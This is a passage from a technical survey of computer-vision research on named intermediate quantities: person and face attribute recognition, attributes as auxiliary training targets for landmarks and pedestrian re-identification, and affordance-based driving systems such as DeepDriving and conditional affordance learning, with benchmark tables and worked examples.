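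They then added 30 poselet-style detectors for heads, torsos and legs to their own system, basing them on deep features instead of edge directions. The system takes the best head, torso and legs inside each person's box, runs these three regions and the whole box through the same network, and gives the combined features to a linear classifier. The table shows the system's results with an 8-layer and a 16-layer network.

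| Input | Mean, 8 layers | Glasses, 8 layers | Mean, 16 layers | Glasses, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole person | 79.1 | 43.3 | 88.4 | 72.5 |
| Whole person and detected parts | 86.0 | 72.5 | 89.5 | 77.7 |

Parts added 6.9 points to the shallow network's score and 1.1 to the deep network's. They removed a third of the shallow network's shortfall from 100 but only about a tenth of the deep network's, so the deep network's smaller room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference. Gkioxari and colleagues suggested that the gain might vanish as networks improved.

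The averages hide the difference on glasses, the case that motivated PANDA. The 8-layer network matched PANDA overall but scored 43.3 on glasses, against PANDA's 70.0. Even with 16 layers, using parts added 5.2 points on glasses. Some of that gain may come from enlarging the head rather than aligning it. In a control with the 8-layer network, cutting the person's box into top, middle and bottom thirds raised the score for glasses to 51.2 and the mean to 81.1, so most of the benefit came from finding the actual parts.

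In 2015, *Person Attribute Recognition with a Jointly-trained Holistic CNN Model* reported that a whole-person network beat every published method on two public benchmarks, including methods that used parts or pose. Later researchers who still wanted local detail mostly let the network find the regions itself. HydraPlus-Net (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2017), a model for pedestrians, uses no part detectors. At each of three depths, a small layer computes eight attention maps, which are grids of weights that are high where the image seems to matter. The network multiplies its features by these maps, which reduces the influence of regions with low weights. Without being trained to do so, one map tended to cover the head and shoulders and another the background.

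Liu and colleagues also released PA-100K, a set of 100,000 surveillance images labelled with 26 attributes. Results are usually reported as mean accuracy, which for each attribute averages the accuracy on people who have it and the accuracy on people who don't, so always answering "no hat" scores only 50%. The attention maps raised mean accuracy to 74.21%, from 72.3% for the plain network. On another pedestrian dataset, HydraPlus-Net's lead over an earlier whole-person network was clearest on attributes such as glasses and handbags.

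In *Rethinking of Pedestrian Attribute Recognition*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2020) got 79.38% with an ordinary ResNet-50 applied to the whole picture. They retrained two attention-based methods on the same ResNet-50 and got 80.10% and 79.04%, no clear improvement. Heat maps showed that the plain network already focused on the relevant region for each attribute. Jia and colleagues concluded that further work on locating attributes doesn't help, and that the harder problem is distinguishing similar items in the same place, such as sandals and sneakers.

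This result weakens the case for explicit parts, but surveillance crops mostly show upright people, a simpler setting than the Berkeley photographs. Jia and colleagues also found that about 58% of the test pictures in another benchmark, PETA, show people who also appear in the training pictures. When they split the data so that no one appeared in both sets, the plain network's mean accuracy fell from 85.11% to 71.84%.

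### Person-attribute models in 2025 and 2026

Recent models start from image-text models such as CLIP and SigLIP 2. *VLM-PAR* (Sellam, Bekhouche and colleagues, 2025) keeps SigLIP 2 fixed, trains only small additional layers and uses no part detectors. It pairs the image with a question for each attribute, such as "What color is the hat?". A layer combines the question's words with the features of each image patch, and a classifier then predicts the answer.

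Some later models still use body parts as a hint. *UAPAR* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds on CLIP and turns each attribute into a sentence such as "A pedestrian wearing a hat". When weighting image regions for that attribute, it adds a learned amount γ for regions where the attribute belongs and subtracts γ elsewhere. The network can override this hint if the image contradicts it, whereas PANDA could make up for a head that its poselets missed only through the whole-person features.

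The table compares mean accuracy on PA-100K. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of predicted attributes that are correct, and recall is the share of true attributes that the model finds.

| Model | Help with body regions | Mean accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, plain network | None | 72.3 | 81.38 |
| Liu and colleagues, HydraPlus-Net | Attention maps | 74.21 | 82.53 |
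| Jia and colleagues, ResNet-50 | None | 79.38 | 86.25 |
| Lou and colleagues | Attention with a body-region hint | 88.48 | 90.46 |
| Sellam and colleagues | Attention guided by questions | 92.88 | 92.32 |

The rows differ in training as well as design, but better pretrained networks appear to have contributed far more than any method for finding body regions. High benchmark scores also don't guarantee good results elsewhere, as Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *UniPAR* that accuracy drops sharply with unfamiliar cameras or lighting. They train one model on several datasets to reduce the problem.

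Every model that must answer yes or no has difficulty with hidden attributes. If a person's head is out of the frame, a score for "hat" is a guess. Lou and colleagues address this by having the network output two amounts of evidence for each attribute, e⁺ for its presence and e⁻ for its absence. With α = e⁺ + 1 and β = e⁻ + 1, the probability is α/(α + β) and the uncertainty is 2/(α + β). With no evidence, the probability is 0.5 and the uncertainty is 1. With four units of evidence on each side, the probability is still 0.5, but the uncertainty is 0.2. An ordinary network would output the same 0.5 in both cases, so a user couldn't tell whether the head was hidden or the hat was ambiguous.

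## Attributes as extra training targets in face and pedestrian networks

PANDA predicts attributes because its users want to know them. Predicting attributes can also help a network learn another task, such as locating the corners of a mouth or recognizing the same pedestrian in footage from two cameras. The network predicts the attributes as an auxiliary task during training. Between 2014 and 2017, several groups found that this improved accuracy on the main task.

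Training on attributes improves the main task through shared features. Separate final layers compute the main answer and each attribute from the same features near the top of the network, so an error in any of these outputs changes the filters that produce the features. In pedestrian matching, the usual labels are only identities, such as "person 12". They mark two people as different without indicating how, so a network could separate them by the pavement behind them. A "backpack" label covers many people in front of many backgrounds, so the backpack itself is the most reliable cue for it. A feature that responds to backpacks also helps with people who weren't in the training set.

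The attributes remain a side output, and engineers often remove the attribute layers after training. In 2020, Koh and colleagues used a network of this kind as a control for their bottleneck models, and it was at least as accurate as an ordinary network.

### Facial landmarks

Landmark detection means finding fixed points on a face. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Facial Landmark Detection by Deep Multi-task Learning*, used five points: the centres of the eyes, the nose and the corners of the mouth. This team was at the Chinese University of Hong Kong and is not the one behind PANDA. They added four auxiliary tasks, which were to predict whether the person wears glasses, whether they are smiling, their gender, and which of five directions the head faces. A smile moves the corners of the mouth, and turning the head brings the eyes closer together in the picture, so recognising either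 gives the network useful information about the points.

The network takes a grey image of 40 by 40 pixels and reduces it to 100 shared features, x. Training minimises

½‖r − Wᵣᵀx‖² − Σₐ λₐ log pₐ + a penalty on large weights,

summed over the training photographs. Here r holds the ten true coordinates of the five points, Wᵣ the weights that turn x into predicted coordinates, pₐ the probability that the network gives to the correct value of auxiliary task a, and λₐ the importance of that task.

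The derivative of this error with respect to x shows how the tasks interact:

Wᵣ(r̂ − r) + Σₐ λₐWₐ(qₐ − yₐ).

r̂ holds the predicted coordinates, Wₐ the weights for task a, qₐ the predicted probabilities for its possible values, and yₐ the true value, written as a list of zeros and a one. All the tasks act on the same 100 numbers. If the network gives a smiling face a "smiling" probability of 0.3, that task's term pushes x towards whatever features indicate a smile, and features that respond to a stretched mouth also help to place its corners. Once the network predicts the attribute confidently and correctly, the term shrinks to almost nothing.

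Some tasks are easier than others. A network soon learns to spot glasses, and if training on them continues, it starts to memorise the training photographs, which can damage the shared features. Zhang and colleagues therefore stopped each auxiliary task separately, as soon as

kM / (S − kM) × (V − L) / (λₐL) > ε.

S and M are the sum and the median of the task's training errors from iteration t − k to the current iteration t. V is the task's current error on held-out photographs, L is its lowest training error so far, and ε is a threshold. The left-hand fraction is small if the training error has just dropped steeply. The right-hand fraction is large if the task does much worse on the held-out photographs than on the training ones.

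For example, with k = 2 and λₐ = 1, a task with recent training errors of 16, 8 and 4 and a held-out error of 5 scores 16/12 × 1/4 = 0.33. A task stuck at 4, 4 and 4 with a held-out error of 8 scores 8/4 × 4/4 = 2. With ε = 1, the improving task would continue and the stuck one would stop. The rule is crude because errors that fall in a straight line, such as 6, 4 and 2, give the same left-hand fraction as errors that don't fall at all.

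In the experiment, training on the glasses task stopped at iteration 250, gender at 350 and head pose at 750. Without the stopping rule, training oscillated and the landmark error was much higher, so badly managed extra tasks can make landmark detection worse.

Zhang and colleagues tested the network on 3,000 difficult photographs, 39% of which showed non-frontal faces. They counted a failure when the mean error exceeded 10% of the distance between the eyes.

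| Training targets | Failures (%) |
|---|---|
| Landmarks only | 35.62 |
| Landmarks and glasses | 32.87 |
| Landmarks and smiling | 32.37 |
| Landmarks and gender | 31.86 |
| Landmarks and head pose | 28.76 |
| Landmarks and all four | 25.00 |

Head pose helped landmark detection most, probably because turning the head moves every landmark. Smiling helped mainly at the nose and the corners of the mouth. With all four tasks, the mean error was 8.0% of the distance between the eyes, compared with 8.5% for the best of six other methods. The network was also about seven times faster than an earlier system that chained 23 networks, so the gain didn't depend on a larger model.

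These results leave open whether any extra task would have helped, for instance by making the training set harder to memorise. Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested this in *Learning and Transferring Multi-task Deep Representation for Face Alignment* (2014) by training one version with an auxiliary task whose labels were random. It hardly improved on training with landmarks alone, whereas training with 22 real attributes and head pose cut the failure rate by more than 7 percentage points. Mouth attributes mostly improved the mouth landmarks, and eye attributes the eye landmarks, which also suggests that the content of the labels matters.

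The same report replaces the stopping rule with weights λₐ that can fall and rise again during training. This change reduced the mean error from 8.21% to 7.95% on a set of celebrity faces.

Predicting landmarks also helps networks classify attributes. *Deep Multi-task Multi-label CNN for Effective Facial Attribute Classification* (Mao, Yan and colleagues, 2020) made attributes the main task and the positions of 72 landmarks the auxiliary one.

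### Locating faces from attribute tags

Face detectors normally learn from boxes that people have drawn around faces. In *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) trained one on tags for the whole picture, such as "smiling" or "rosy cheeks", instead of boxes.

"Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild" (2015) takes a network already trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories and continues its training on face attribute tags. It then removes the layers that predict the tags and averages the maps in the fifth convolutional layer into one grid, which has high values over the head and shoulders. A second network, trained the same way, repeats the procedure on that region to find the face. The finished detector no longer predicts attributes, although it would not work without having been trained on them.

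Training on attribute tags can teach a network to locate faces because little outside a face helps to predict "pointy nose". A large set of tags also covers many kinds of face, and the network located faces less well when Liu and colleagues reduced the number of attributes. At a setting that gives one false alarm per hundred pictures, the detector found 93% of faces, and the commercial detector Face++ found 85%. On 3,876 mobile phone photographs, it led other detectors by 7 points at a looser setting of one false alarm per ten pictures.

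### CelebA

To train and test these networks, Liu and colleagues built CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of 10,000 celebrities. A labelling company marked 40 attributes and five landmarks in every photograph, giving more than eight million attribute labels in all. Each photograph has its own labels, unlike the animal photographs in zero-shot recognition, which are given the attributes listed for their class. Liu and colleagues split the set by person, using 8,000 people to train the networks, 1,000 to train the final classifiers and the remaining 1,000 for testing, so the results can't come from recognising faces seen in training.

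The complete system finds the face and then predicts its attributes with another network, ANet. It averaged 87% accuracy over the 40 attributes. A version of PANDA adapted to faces got 85% when given the true landmark positions, but 79% when it found the face parts itself.

These are plain accuracies, which overstate how well the system recognizes rare attributes. It scored 98% on "bald", but Mao and colleagues point out that very few CelebA photographs show a bald person. The lowest scores were 66% for "oval face" and 68% for "big lips". Mao and colleagues class both as subjective attributes, which can confuse people too, so some of the error probably comes from the labels.

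Another of the 40 attributes is "attractive". In ANet, the weights for "attractive" grouped with those for "heavy makeup". A unit trained on such a label reproduces the labellers' judgement, though its name suggests something more objective. In *A Survey of Deep Facial Attribute Analysis*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2018) describe CelebA and a smaller dataset introduced with it as the most commonly used face-attribute datasets. They warn that pictures of celebrities and people in the news differ from everyday pictures in lighting, pose and attributes.

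### Attribute units that form without attribute labels

Liu and colleagues first trained ANet to tell 8,000 celebrities apart, without attribute labels, and then trained it further on attributes. Between the two stages, they examined the units in its top layer. For each unit, they sorted face photographs into groups with high, medium and low responses and averaged the pictures in each group. For some units, the average face changed smoothly along an easily named quality, such as gender or race. They also list age among the concepts the network had learned from identity training.

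Such units are useful for telling people apart, because gender and race rule out many candidates and stay the same in every photograph of a person. Hats and facial expressions vary, so training on identity should suppress them. Consistent with this, features from the top layer predicted attributes such as gender and race better than features from lower layers did, but were relatively weak on expressions, hats and sunglasses.

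Training on attributes then produced units for many more qualities, including bangs and brown hair. For any one attribute, the best 10% of units reached 90% of the full network's performance. Without the identity stage, accuracy on CelebA fell from 87% to 83%.

The units' names are based on people looking at average faces. This is weaker evidence than the test Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, because an average can hide a mixed response. But the layer comparison measures prediction directly, and it shows that features trained only on identity contain information about gender and race. Leaving a concept off a model's list of named features therefore doesn't keep it out of the unnamed ones.

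### Matching pedestrians between cameras

In person re-identification, a system receives a photograph of a pedestrian from one camera and ranks photographs from other cameras by how likely they are to show the same person. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of searches in which the top result is correct.

Lin, Zheng and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Person Re-identification by Attribute and Identity Learning*, labelled two public datasets with attributes. They used 27 attributes for Market-1501, which has images from six cameras, and 23 for DukeMTMC-reID. The Market-1501 attributes cover gender, age, hair length, clothing, bags, hats and 17 clothing colours. The annotators labelled each person rather than each image, so someone with a backpack has the label "backpack" even in images where it is hidden. This keeps the work small, at about 17,600 labels for the 651 people in the main experiment.

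The network is a ResNet-50 with one output layer for identity and one for each of the M attributes. Its training error is

L = λL_ID + (1/M) Σₘ Lₘ,

where L_ID is the error in identity and Lₘ the error in attribute m. Here λ multiplies the main task, whereas in the general recipe for named layers it multiplies the concepts. Lin and colleagues tried different values on 100 held-out people and chose λ = 8, so the average attribute error counts an eighth as much as the identity error. Accuracy fell on either side of that region. At λ = 0 the network learns only from attributes, and as λ grows it approaches one trained only on identity.

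The people in the test set don't appear in training, so the identity layer has no output for them. Lin and colleagues therefore ignore all the output layers when searching and rank photographs by the distance between their 2,048 shared features. A wrong "backpack" prediction has no direct effect on this ranking.

The table shows the effect of the training labels, with 651 training identities on Market-1501 and 702 on DukeMTMC-reID.

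| Training labels | Market-1501, rank-1 | Market-1501, mAP | DukeMTMC-reID, rank-1 | DukeMTMC-reID, mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity only | 70.51 | 48.19 | 64.22 | 43.50 |
| Attributes only | 49.76 | 23.95 | 52.91 | 31.23 |
| Both | 82.98 | 61.98 | 70.69 | 51.88 |

On Market-1501, adding attributes removed about two fifths of the identity network's rank-1 errors. Adding 100 more people to the training set instead raised its accuracy only from 70.51% to 73.69%. The gain from attributes was 12.5 points on Market-1501 and 6.5 on DukeMTMC-reID, while an older, weaker network gained 5.4 on Market-1501. The lead also narrowed when Lin and colleagues added up to 500,000 irrelevant pictures to the collection.

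They also trained the network with one attribute missing at a time. Leaving out the type of bag lowered the score by 2.34 points on Market-1501, and leaving out shoe colour lowered it by 4.85 on DukeMTMC-reID. Leaving out hats improved the results very slightly.

Joint training improved the shared features but hardly improved the attribute predictions. Their mean accuracy rose from 84.64% to 85.33% on Market-1501 and from 80.07% to 80.12% on DukeMTMC-reID, and accuracy fell for some attributes, including gender.

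### Are attributes enough to identify someone?

The attribute-only network ranked the right person first in 49.76% of searches without training on identity labels, so attributes carry a lot of information about who someone is. Its score was 20.75 points lower than the identity-only network's. A full bottleneck that compared only the predictions for the 27 attribute labels would probably do worse, because this search compared 2,048 features, which may hold details that no label covers.

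Several people can share the same attribute description, even though the labels allow 147,456 different descriptions if each garment has one colour, and the test set has only 750 people. Most of the people in both datasets are students, many of whom probably dress alike. Prediction errors add to the problem. Lin and colleagues report accuracy for 12 groups of attributes on Market-1501. If each were right 85% of the time, independently of the others, all 12 would be right in only about one photograph in seven. Identity labels let the network use any detail but don't specify which ones. These different weaknesses would explain why training on both kinds of label works better than training on either alone.

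*An Empirical Study of Person Re-Identification with Attributes* (Shree, Chao and Campbell, 2020) tested more directly how well attributes describe a person. Instead of a photograph, the user supplies a list of attributes, as a witness might, and the system looks for a matching person. The study therefore checks whether attributes alone can identify people, not whether auxiliary training helps.

One study linked features from a modern re-identification network to 44 attributes using three zero-shot methods, including DAP and the closed-form method of Romera-Paredes and Torr. Among 316 people, DAP ranked the right person first in 7.0% of searches and the closed-form method in 8.9%. Guessing would give about 0.3%, so the attributes narrow the search considerably but seldom identify the person. These results can't be compared directly with Lin's because the photographs are small and come from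 a different dataset.

Those results used attributes that experts had marked while looking at the pictures. Shree and colleagues then asked ten graduate students to study photographs for 15 seconds each and answer questions from memory. The students did no better than chance on the type of upper garment, the colour of the shoes and what the person was carrying. When ten further students described 50 people using only the attributes that had proved memorable, on average 12 of the 34 values were missing or wrong. With these descriptions instead of the experts', DAP put the right person among its top five in 44% of searches, down from 72%. The samples are small, but people who edit a named layer face the same difficulty, since a correction helps only if they know the right value.

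### Attribute supervision since 2017

Other groups have since found that attribute labels improve re-identification. *Attribute-Aware Attention Model for Fine-grained Representation Learning* (2019) reports that a network for Market-1501 performed better when trained on both identity and attributes than on identity alone. *Video Person Re-identification using Attribute-enhanced Features* (2021) tests whether such gains come from the labels or from the components added alongside them. It compares results with and without the attribute error and finds that the labels significantly improve both rank-1 accuracy and mAP.

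Researchers were still using attributes for this task in 2025. *Coarse Attribute Prediction with Task Agnostic Distillation* (2025) applies attribute prediction to people who change their clothes between sightings, where the clothing labels that helped Lin's network could be misleading. *Person Re-Identification System at Semantic Level based on Pedestrian Attributes Ontology* (2025) combines matching by attributes with matching by unnamed features of the whole image. Its attributes are an extra input to the match instead of a side output, so a wrong attribute can change the ranking.

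*Attribute Guidance With Inherent Pseudo-label For Occluded Person Re-identification* (2025) uses attributes to match people who are partly hidden. Its guidance comes from pseudo-labels, which are labels generated by a program rather than a person.

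## Driving and robot control from named road and scene measurements

In 2015 a group at Princeton built a driving system in which a network estimates a few named quantities, such as the distance to the car ahead, and a short hand-written program uses them to drive the car. These quantities had a much larger role than the attributes in pedestrian re-identification, which served mostly as extra training targets.

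### Three routes from camera to steering wheel

Most self-driving systems of the time used separate components to detect lanes, signs, pedestrians and cars, combined the results into a model of the scene, and planned a path from it. Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) argued in *DeepDriving* that most of what these systems computed was irrelevant to the driving decision, which only requires control of direction and speed. Each component was also an open research problem, and most systems needed laser scanners, radar and detailed maps.

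The opposite approach, which dates from the late 1980s, trains a single network on recordings of human drivers to map the image straight to a steering angle. Chen and colleagues point out that drivers respond differently to nearly identical images. Behind a slow car, one driver stays in lane, another passes on the left and a third on the right. If half the recordings steer 10 degrees left and half 10 degrees right, a network trained to minimise the squared error will output 0 degrees and drive into the car.

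*DeepDriving* (Chen et al., 2015) proposes an approach between parsing the whole scene and mapping images directly to driving actions. Its network predicts a small set of quantities that matter for control, and a simple controller turns them into steering and speed. The paper calls this approach direct perception and the quantities affordance indicators, after a term from the psychologist James Gibson. *Conditional Affordance Learning for Driving in Urban Environments* (Sauer, Savinov and Geiger, 2018) defines affordances as attributes of the environment that limit which actions are allowed. For example, the distance to the car ahead limits how much a driver can speed up.

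### DeepDriving's thirteen indicators

DeepDriving handles highways with one to three lanes. Its network outputs 13 numbers.

| When it applies | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Always | Angle between the car and the road |
| Car inside a lane | Distances to four lane markings (both edges of the car's own lane and the far edges of the lanes beside it) and to the nearest car ahead in each of the three lanes |
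| Car on a lane marking | Distances to that marking and the ones on either side, and to the nearest car ahead in each of the two lanes beside it |

Every indicator except the angle can also be inactive, for instance when there is no left lane.

The training data came from TORCS, an open-source racing game. One person drove for 12 hours while the game recorded 484,815 screenshots with the true value of every indicator. The driver deliberately left the road and hit other cars, so that the network would have examples of situations a careful driver avoids. The network is a standard AlexNet with 13 outputs, trained from scratch to minimise squared error.

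The controller steers with one formula,

steering = C × (angle − offset / road width),

where offset is the car's distance from the centre line of the lane it should be in, and C is a constant that depends on driving conditions. When the car comes up behind another, the controller checks whether the left lane exists and is free, then the right lane, and slows down if neither is available. To change lanes, it measures the offset from the centre of the new lane.

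In this example, which uses invented readings, the car is in the right-hand lane of a two-lane road 8 metres wide. Steering is positive to the left, the offset is positive when the car is left of centre, and the angle is positive when the car points to the right of the road's direction.

| Indicator | Reading |
|---|---|
| Angle | 0.02 radians |
| Left edge of own lane | 1.2 m |
| Right edge of own lane | 2.8 m |
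| Car ahead, own lane | 12 m |
| Car ahead, left lane | 50 m |

The lane is 4 metres wide and the car is 0.8 metres left of its centre. If the road ahead were empty, the steering command would be C × (0.02 − 0.8/8) = −0.08C, a slight correction to the right. But there is a car 12 metres ahead and the left lane is free, so the controller aims for the centre of the left lane, 3.2 metres to the car's left. The offset is then −3.2 and the command is C × (0.02 + 3.2/8) = 0.42C, a turn to the left.

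Now suppose an engineer knows that the left-lane reading is wrong and changes it from 50 to 10 metres. The controller rejects the left lane, finds no lane on the right, and stays behind the car. Its target speed is then

v = v_max × (1 − exp(−c × distance / v_max − b)).

With v_max = 20 metres per second (72 km/h, the system's normal speed), c = 1 and b = −0.25, the car would stop 5 metres behind a stationary vehicle. At 12 metres, the target speed is 20 × (1 − exp(−0.35)) ≈ 5.9 metres per second, or 21 km/h. One edit changed both the steering and the speed, and every step between the edit and the result is named. The named measurements form a full bottleneck, since the only other input, the car's own speed, doesn't come from the image.

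### How accurate the readings were

On tracks and cars absent from training, the average error was 0.16 metres for each edge of the car's own lane. Errors of that size would shift the steering command in the example by at most 0.02C. The average error in the distance to the car ahead, 4.7 metres, matters more. A reading of 16.7 metres instead of 12 would raise the target speed from 21 to 32 km/h. But the average includes cars up to 50 metres away, and Chen and colleagues found the readings reliable up to about 30 metres. The controller recalculates ten times a second, so a single bad reading has little effect.

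DeepDriving drove in the game without any collisions. Chen's group also trained a network to map images straight to steering. It followed empty roads easily, but in traffic it drove erratically and often hit the car ahead. The comparison unfairly favours direct perception, because the steering network had just over 80,000 training images in traffic, about a sixth as many as DeepDriving.

DeepDriving was tested on recordings of real roads but never drove a real car. Chen and colleagues ran the game-trained network on smartphone videos taken from a car. It usually identified the correct lane, but they had no true distances to check its estimates against. They then trained a separate network on KITTI, a set of real street recordings with laser measurements, to locate the nearest cars ahead. Its average error was 6.30 metres, compared with 6.27 metres for a conventional car detector whose boxes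 they converted to distances.

The indicators also leave out traffic behind the car. The system has no rear view, so it can't tell whether it is safe to move back after overtaking. Chen and colleagues assumed that their car was always faster than the traffic and let it change lanes once enough time had passed. The car could therefore pull into the path of a faster one even if a person had confirmed that all 13 readings were right.

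### City streets and a navigation command

Sauer's group extended direct perception to towns, where a car must also obey traffic lights and choose a direction at junctions, with a system called conditional affordance learning. It predicts six indicators. Three are categories: whether there is a red light, whether an obstacle requires an emergency stop, and which speed sign (30, 60, 90 or none) the car is passing. The other three are the distance to the car ahead, the angle to the road and the distance from the centre line.

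At a junction, the angle and the distance from the centre line depend on where the car is going. A route planner therefore sends a command, "left", "right" or "straight", which selects one of three groups of output units in the network. Sauer and colleagues decided against having the network predict all three sets of values and letting the controller choose, because the turning lanes leave the picture when the car goes straight, so the network would have to learn values that it can't estimate.

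The controller gives priority to emergency stops, then to red lights, excess speed, following another car, and finally cruising. It brakes for a red light only if the network's probability for one exceeds 0.9, but it makes an emergency stop if the probability of an obstacle exceeds 0.7, because missing an obstacle is worse than a false alarm. An engineer can change either threshold without retraining the network.

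Sauer and colleagues trained the network on about 240,000 images from one town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, and tested it there and in a second town. They compared it with a modular pipeline that reconstructs the scene, an end-to-end network that imitates recorded driving and receives the navigation command, and a network trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The table shows the percentage of trips completed in the hardest task, driving across town among other cars and pedestrians.

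| System | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| End-to-end imitation | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Conditional affordance learning | 83 | 82 | 64 | 64 |

The indicators gave no advantage over imitation in the training town, and on some measures the system drove worse there. It strayed into the opposite lane every 6.7 kilometres, compared with every 33.4 for the imitation network. In the new town, the system completed 64% of trips and drove 26.5 kilometres per collision with a pedestrian, while the imitation network completed 38% and drove 1.9 kilometres per collision.

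The named layer may not explain the whole gain. Sauer's network processes a sequence of video frames, and in a separate test its error in the angle to the road was 74% lower than the best single-frame version's. It also learned from six labels per image, which are available automatically in the simulator but would not be on a real road.

The system completed fewer trips than the imitation network in only one case, driving straight in the new town, where it completed 93% and the imitation network 97%. Sauer and colleagues traced the failures to one weather condition in which trees cast shadows on the street. The shadows distorted the estimated distance from the centre line, and the car drifted off the road. The indicators made this error visible, whereas in an end-to-end network it would appear only as bad steering.

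### From a simulator to a real truck

The bottleneck can also be an image. *Driving Policy Transfer via Modularity and Abstraction* (Müller, Koltun and colleagues, 2018) uses one network to label each pixel "road" or "not road" and passes only this map and a navigation command to a second network. The second network outputs two waypoints for the car to drive through, 5 and 20 metres away, and a standard controller steers towards them.

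The map leaves out texture, lighting and weather, where a simulator differs most from a real street. Müller and colleagues trained the driving network entirely in the CARLA simulator, but trained the road-segmentation network on Cityscapes, a public dataset of real street photographs. On a small set of real test images, this road-segmentation network had a mean IoU of 87.4. One trained in the simulator scored 97.5 on simulated images but only 56.7 on the real ones. The driving network learned from the road-segmentation network's imperfect output instead of perfect maps, so it trained on the kind of errors it would encounter on real streets.

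They then ran the system on a one-fifth-scale truck without further training. It succeeded in 9 of 11 short road-following trials, and in all 11 when they had also artificially varied the training images. The best network that drove directly from the image succeeded in 3. On three longer routes totalling 2.8 kilometres, the truck missed 4 of 23 turns on the first attempt but made them on the second, and it had to be rescued once after getting stuck on a kerb.

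In the simulator, a network that turned the road map directly into steering and throttle commands performed poorly overall, and one that turned the image into waypoints without the road map completed no trips in unfamiliar weather. Only the network that used both the road map and waypoints did well across towns and weather.

Müller and colleagues note that the two-colour map omits lane markings, signs, traffic lights and moving obstacles, and they collected the training drives on streets without other traffic. Semantic bottleneck networks for segmentation later used many more scene concepts.

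### Mid-level vision for robots and game agents

Road measurements are specific to cars. In *Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies*, Sax, Emi and colleagues (2018) tested whether general visual skills would help an agent move around indoors. They took 20 networks, each pretrained on one task such as estimating depth, finding edges or classifying objects, and kept their weights fixed. An agent then learned by reinforcement in scans of real buildings, using one network's output instead of the raw image. It had to find a wooden crate, explore as much space as possible, or reach given coordinates.

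The control agent always received the same fixed image. In unfamiliar buildings, agents that had learned from raw pixels rarely did better than this blind agent, so they had mostly memorised the training building. For each task, several of the pretrained networks gave better results.

A larger version of the study, *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019), used 24 networks. Agents with these features needed 15% as many training frames to match the best reward of agents trained on raw pixels, and 8 training buildings instead of 72. The study also measured success weighted by path length, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for direct routes. With four training buildings, agents using features scored 0.65 in new buildings and agents using pixels scored 0.46, although both earned similar rewards in the buildings where they had trained.

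Object classification was the most useful skill for finding the crate and distance estimation for exploring, but neither did especially well on the other task. The rankings of the 24 networks were practically unrelated between tasks, with correlations from −0.09 to 0.15. To address this, the study used a small set of features chosen to cover many needs. A set of four scored 0.749 on reaching coordinates, compared with 0.76 for the best single feature chosen with knowledge of the task.

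Sax and colleagues also found that, in a simulator based on the video game *Doom*, agents trained on pixels did as well as agents trained on the features once the training rooms had varied wall textures resembling those in the test. The features therefore seem to substitute for variety in the training data.

In *Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?*, Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun (2019) gave agents the image together with maps of depth, object types, motion and surface colour from the game engine. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, the maps roughly doubled the share of successful trips, both in city driving and on a mountain trail. In *Doom* battles, where surface colour was not available, the maps raised the number of enemies killed by more than 20%. Depth and object types helped most.

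Perfect maps are not available outside a game, so Zhou's team also had a small network predict them from the image. Performance still improved on all three tasks. To test whether the architecture alone explained the improvement, they trained the same combined network without map labels. This version needed about ten times as much data to match the one that learned to predict maps. All versions completed at least 94% of trips on the training tracks, so the benefit was in handling new places.

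### Learning faster and being checkable

These experiments support the claim that intermediate vision helps an agent learn from less data and cope with new surroundings. They provide much less evidence about whether a person can check the agent, which requires that the person can read the intermediate values and that the agent's decision depends on them.

| System | What the controller receives | Readable? | Does the raw image also reach it? |
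|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDriving | 13 road measurements and the car's speed | Yes | No |
| Conditional affordance learning | Six indicators and the car's speed | Yes | No |
| Müller and colleagues | Map of the road and a navigation command | Yes | No |
| Sax and colleagues | Internal features of vision networks | No | No |
| Zhou and colleagues | Maps and the image | Partly | Yes |

Sax's agents learned much faster, but their inputs are not readable. Each network has a named task, such as computing a depth map or a label, but the agent receives the network's internal features instead of that output, and the individual numbers in those features have no names. Zhou's agents receive readable maps, but they also receive the image, so an agent could ignore an obstacle that the depth map shows correctly. Faster learning therefore doesn't show that a system can be checked.

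The evidence for the two claims is also of different kinds. Zhou's and Sax's groups ran controlled comparisons over many trials. The case for checking rests mostly on diagnosed faults, such as the tree shadows, and on a person's ability to follow the controller's arithmetic. This evidence doesn't show how often engineers would find a fault this way, or how much sooner.

### Readable outputs in current driving systems

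*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) used a hand-chosen list of indicators, called affordances, as the input to a learned driving policy. It described doing without hand-designed affordances as the ultimate goal, because that would let the method scale to more varied situations.

Driving research still uses true bottlenecks. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024) inserts a layer of named situations, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", into an existing planner. The modified planner scores possible trajectories using only these concepts and is trained to favor the same trajectories as the original. The concepts describe situations rather than distances, so a person can learn why the car is braking but not its estimate of the distance to the obstacle.

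More often, the readable quantities are now extra outputs. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes a common training objective that adds perception error to planning error, much as the face and pedestrian networks added attribute error. According to the paper, this approach produces interpretable outputs that help engineers diagnose failures.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, describes its own driving model in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). The model is trained end to end, and its parts exchange learned embeddings, which are long lists of unnamed numbers. It also produces a compact, structured set of named quantities that describe objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout. Waymo uses these structured outputs to check the car's decisions while it drives, to run simulations efficiently, and to provide feedback in training. The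 embeddings carry information outside the structured outputs, so the driving decision may not depend on the listed objects.

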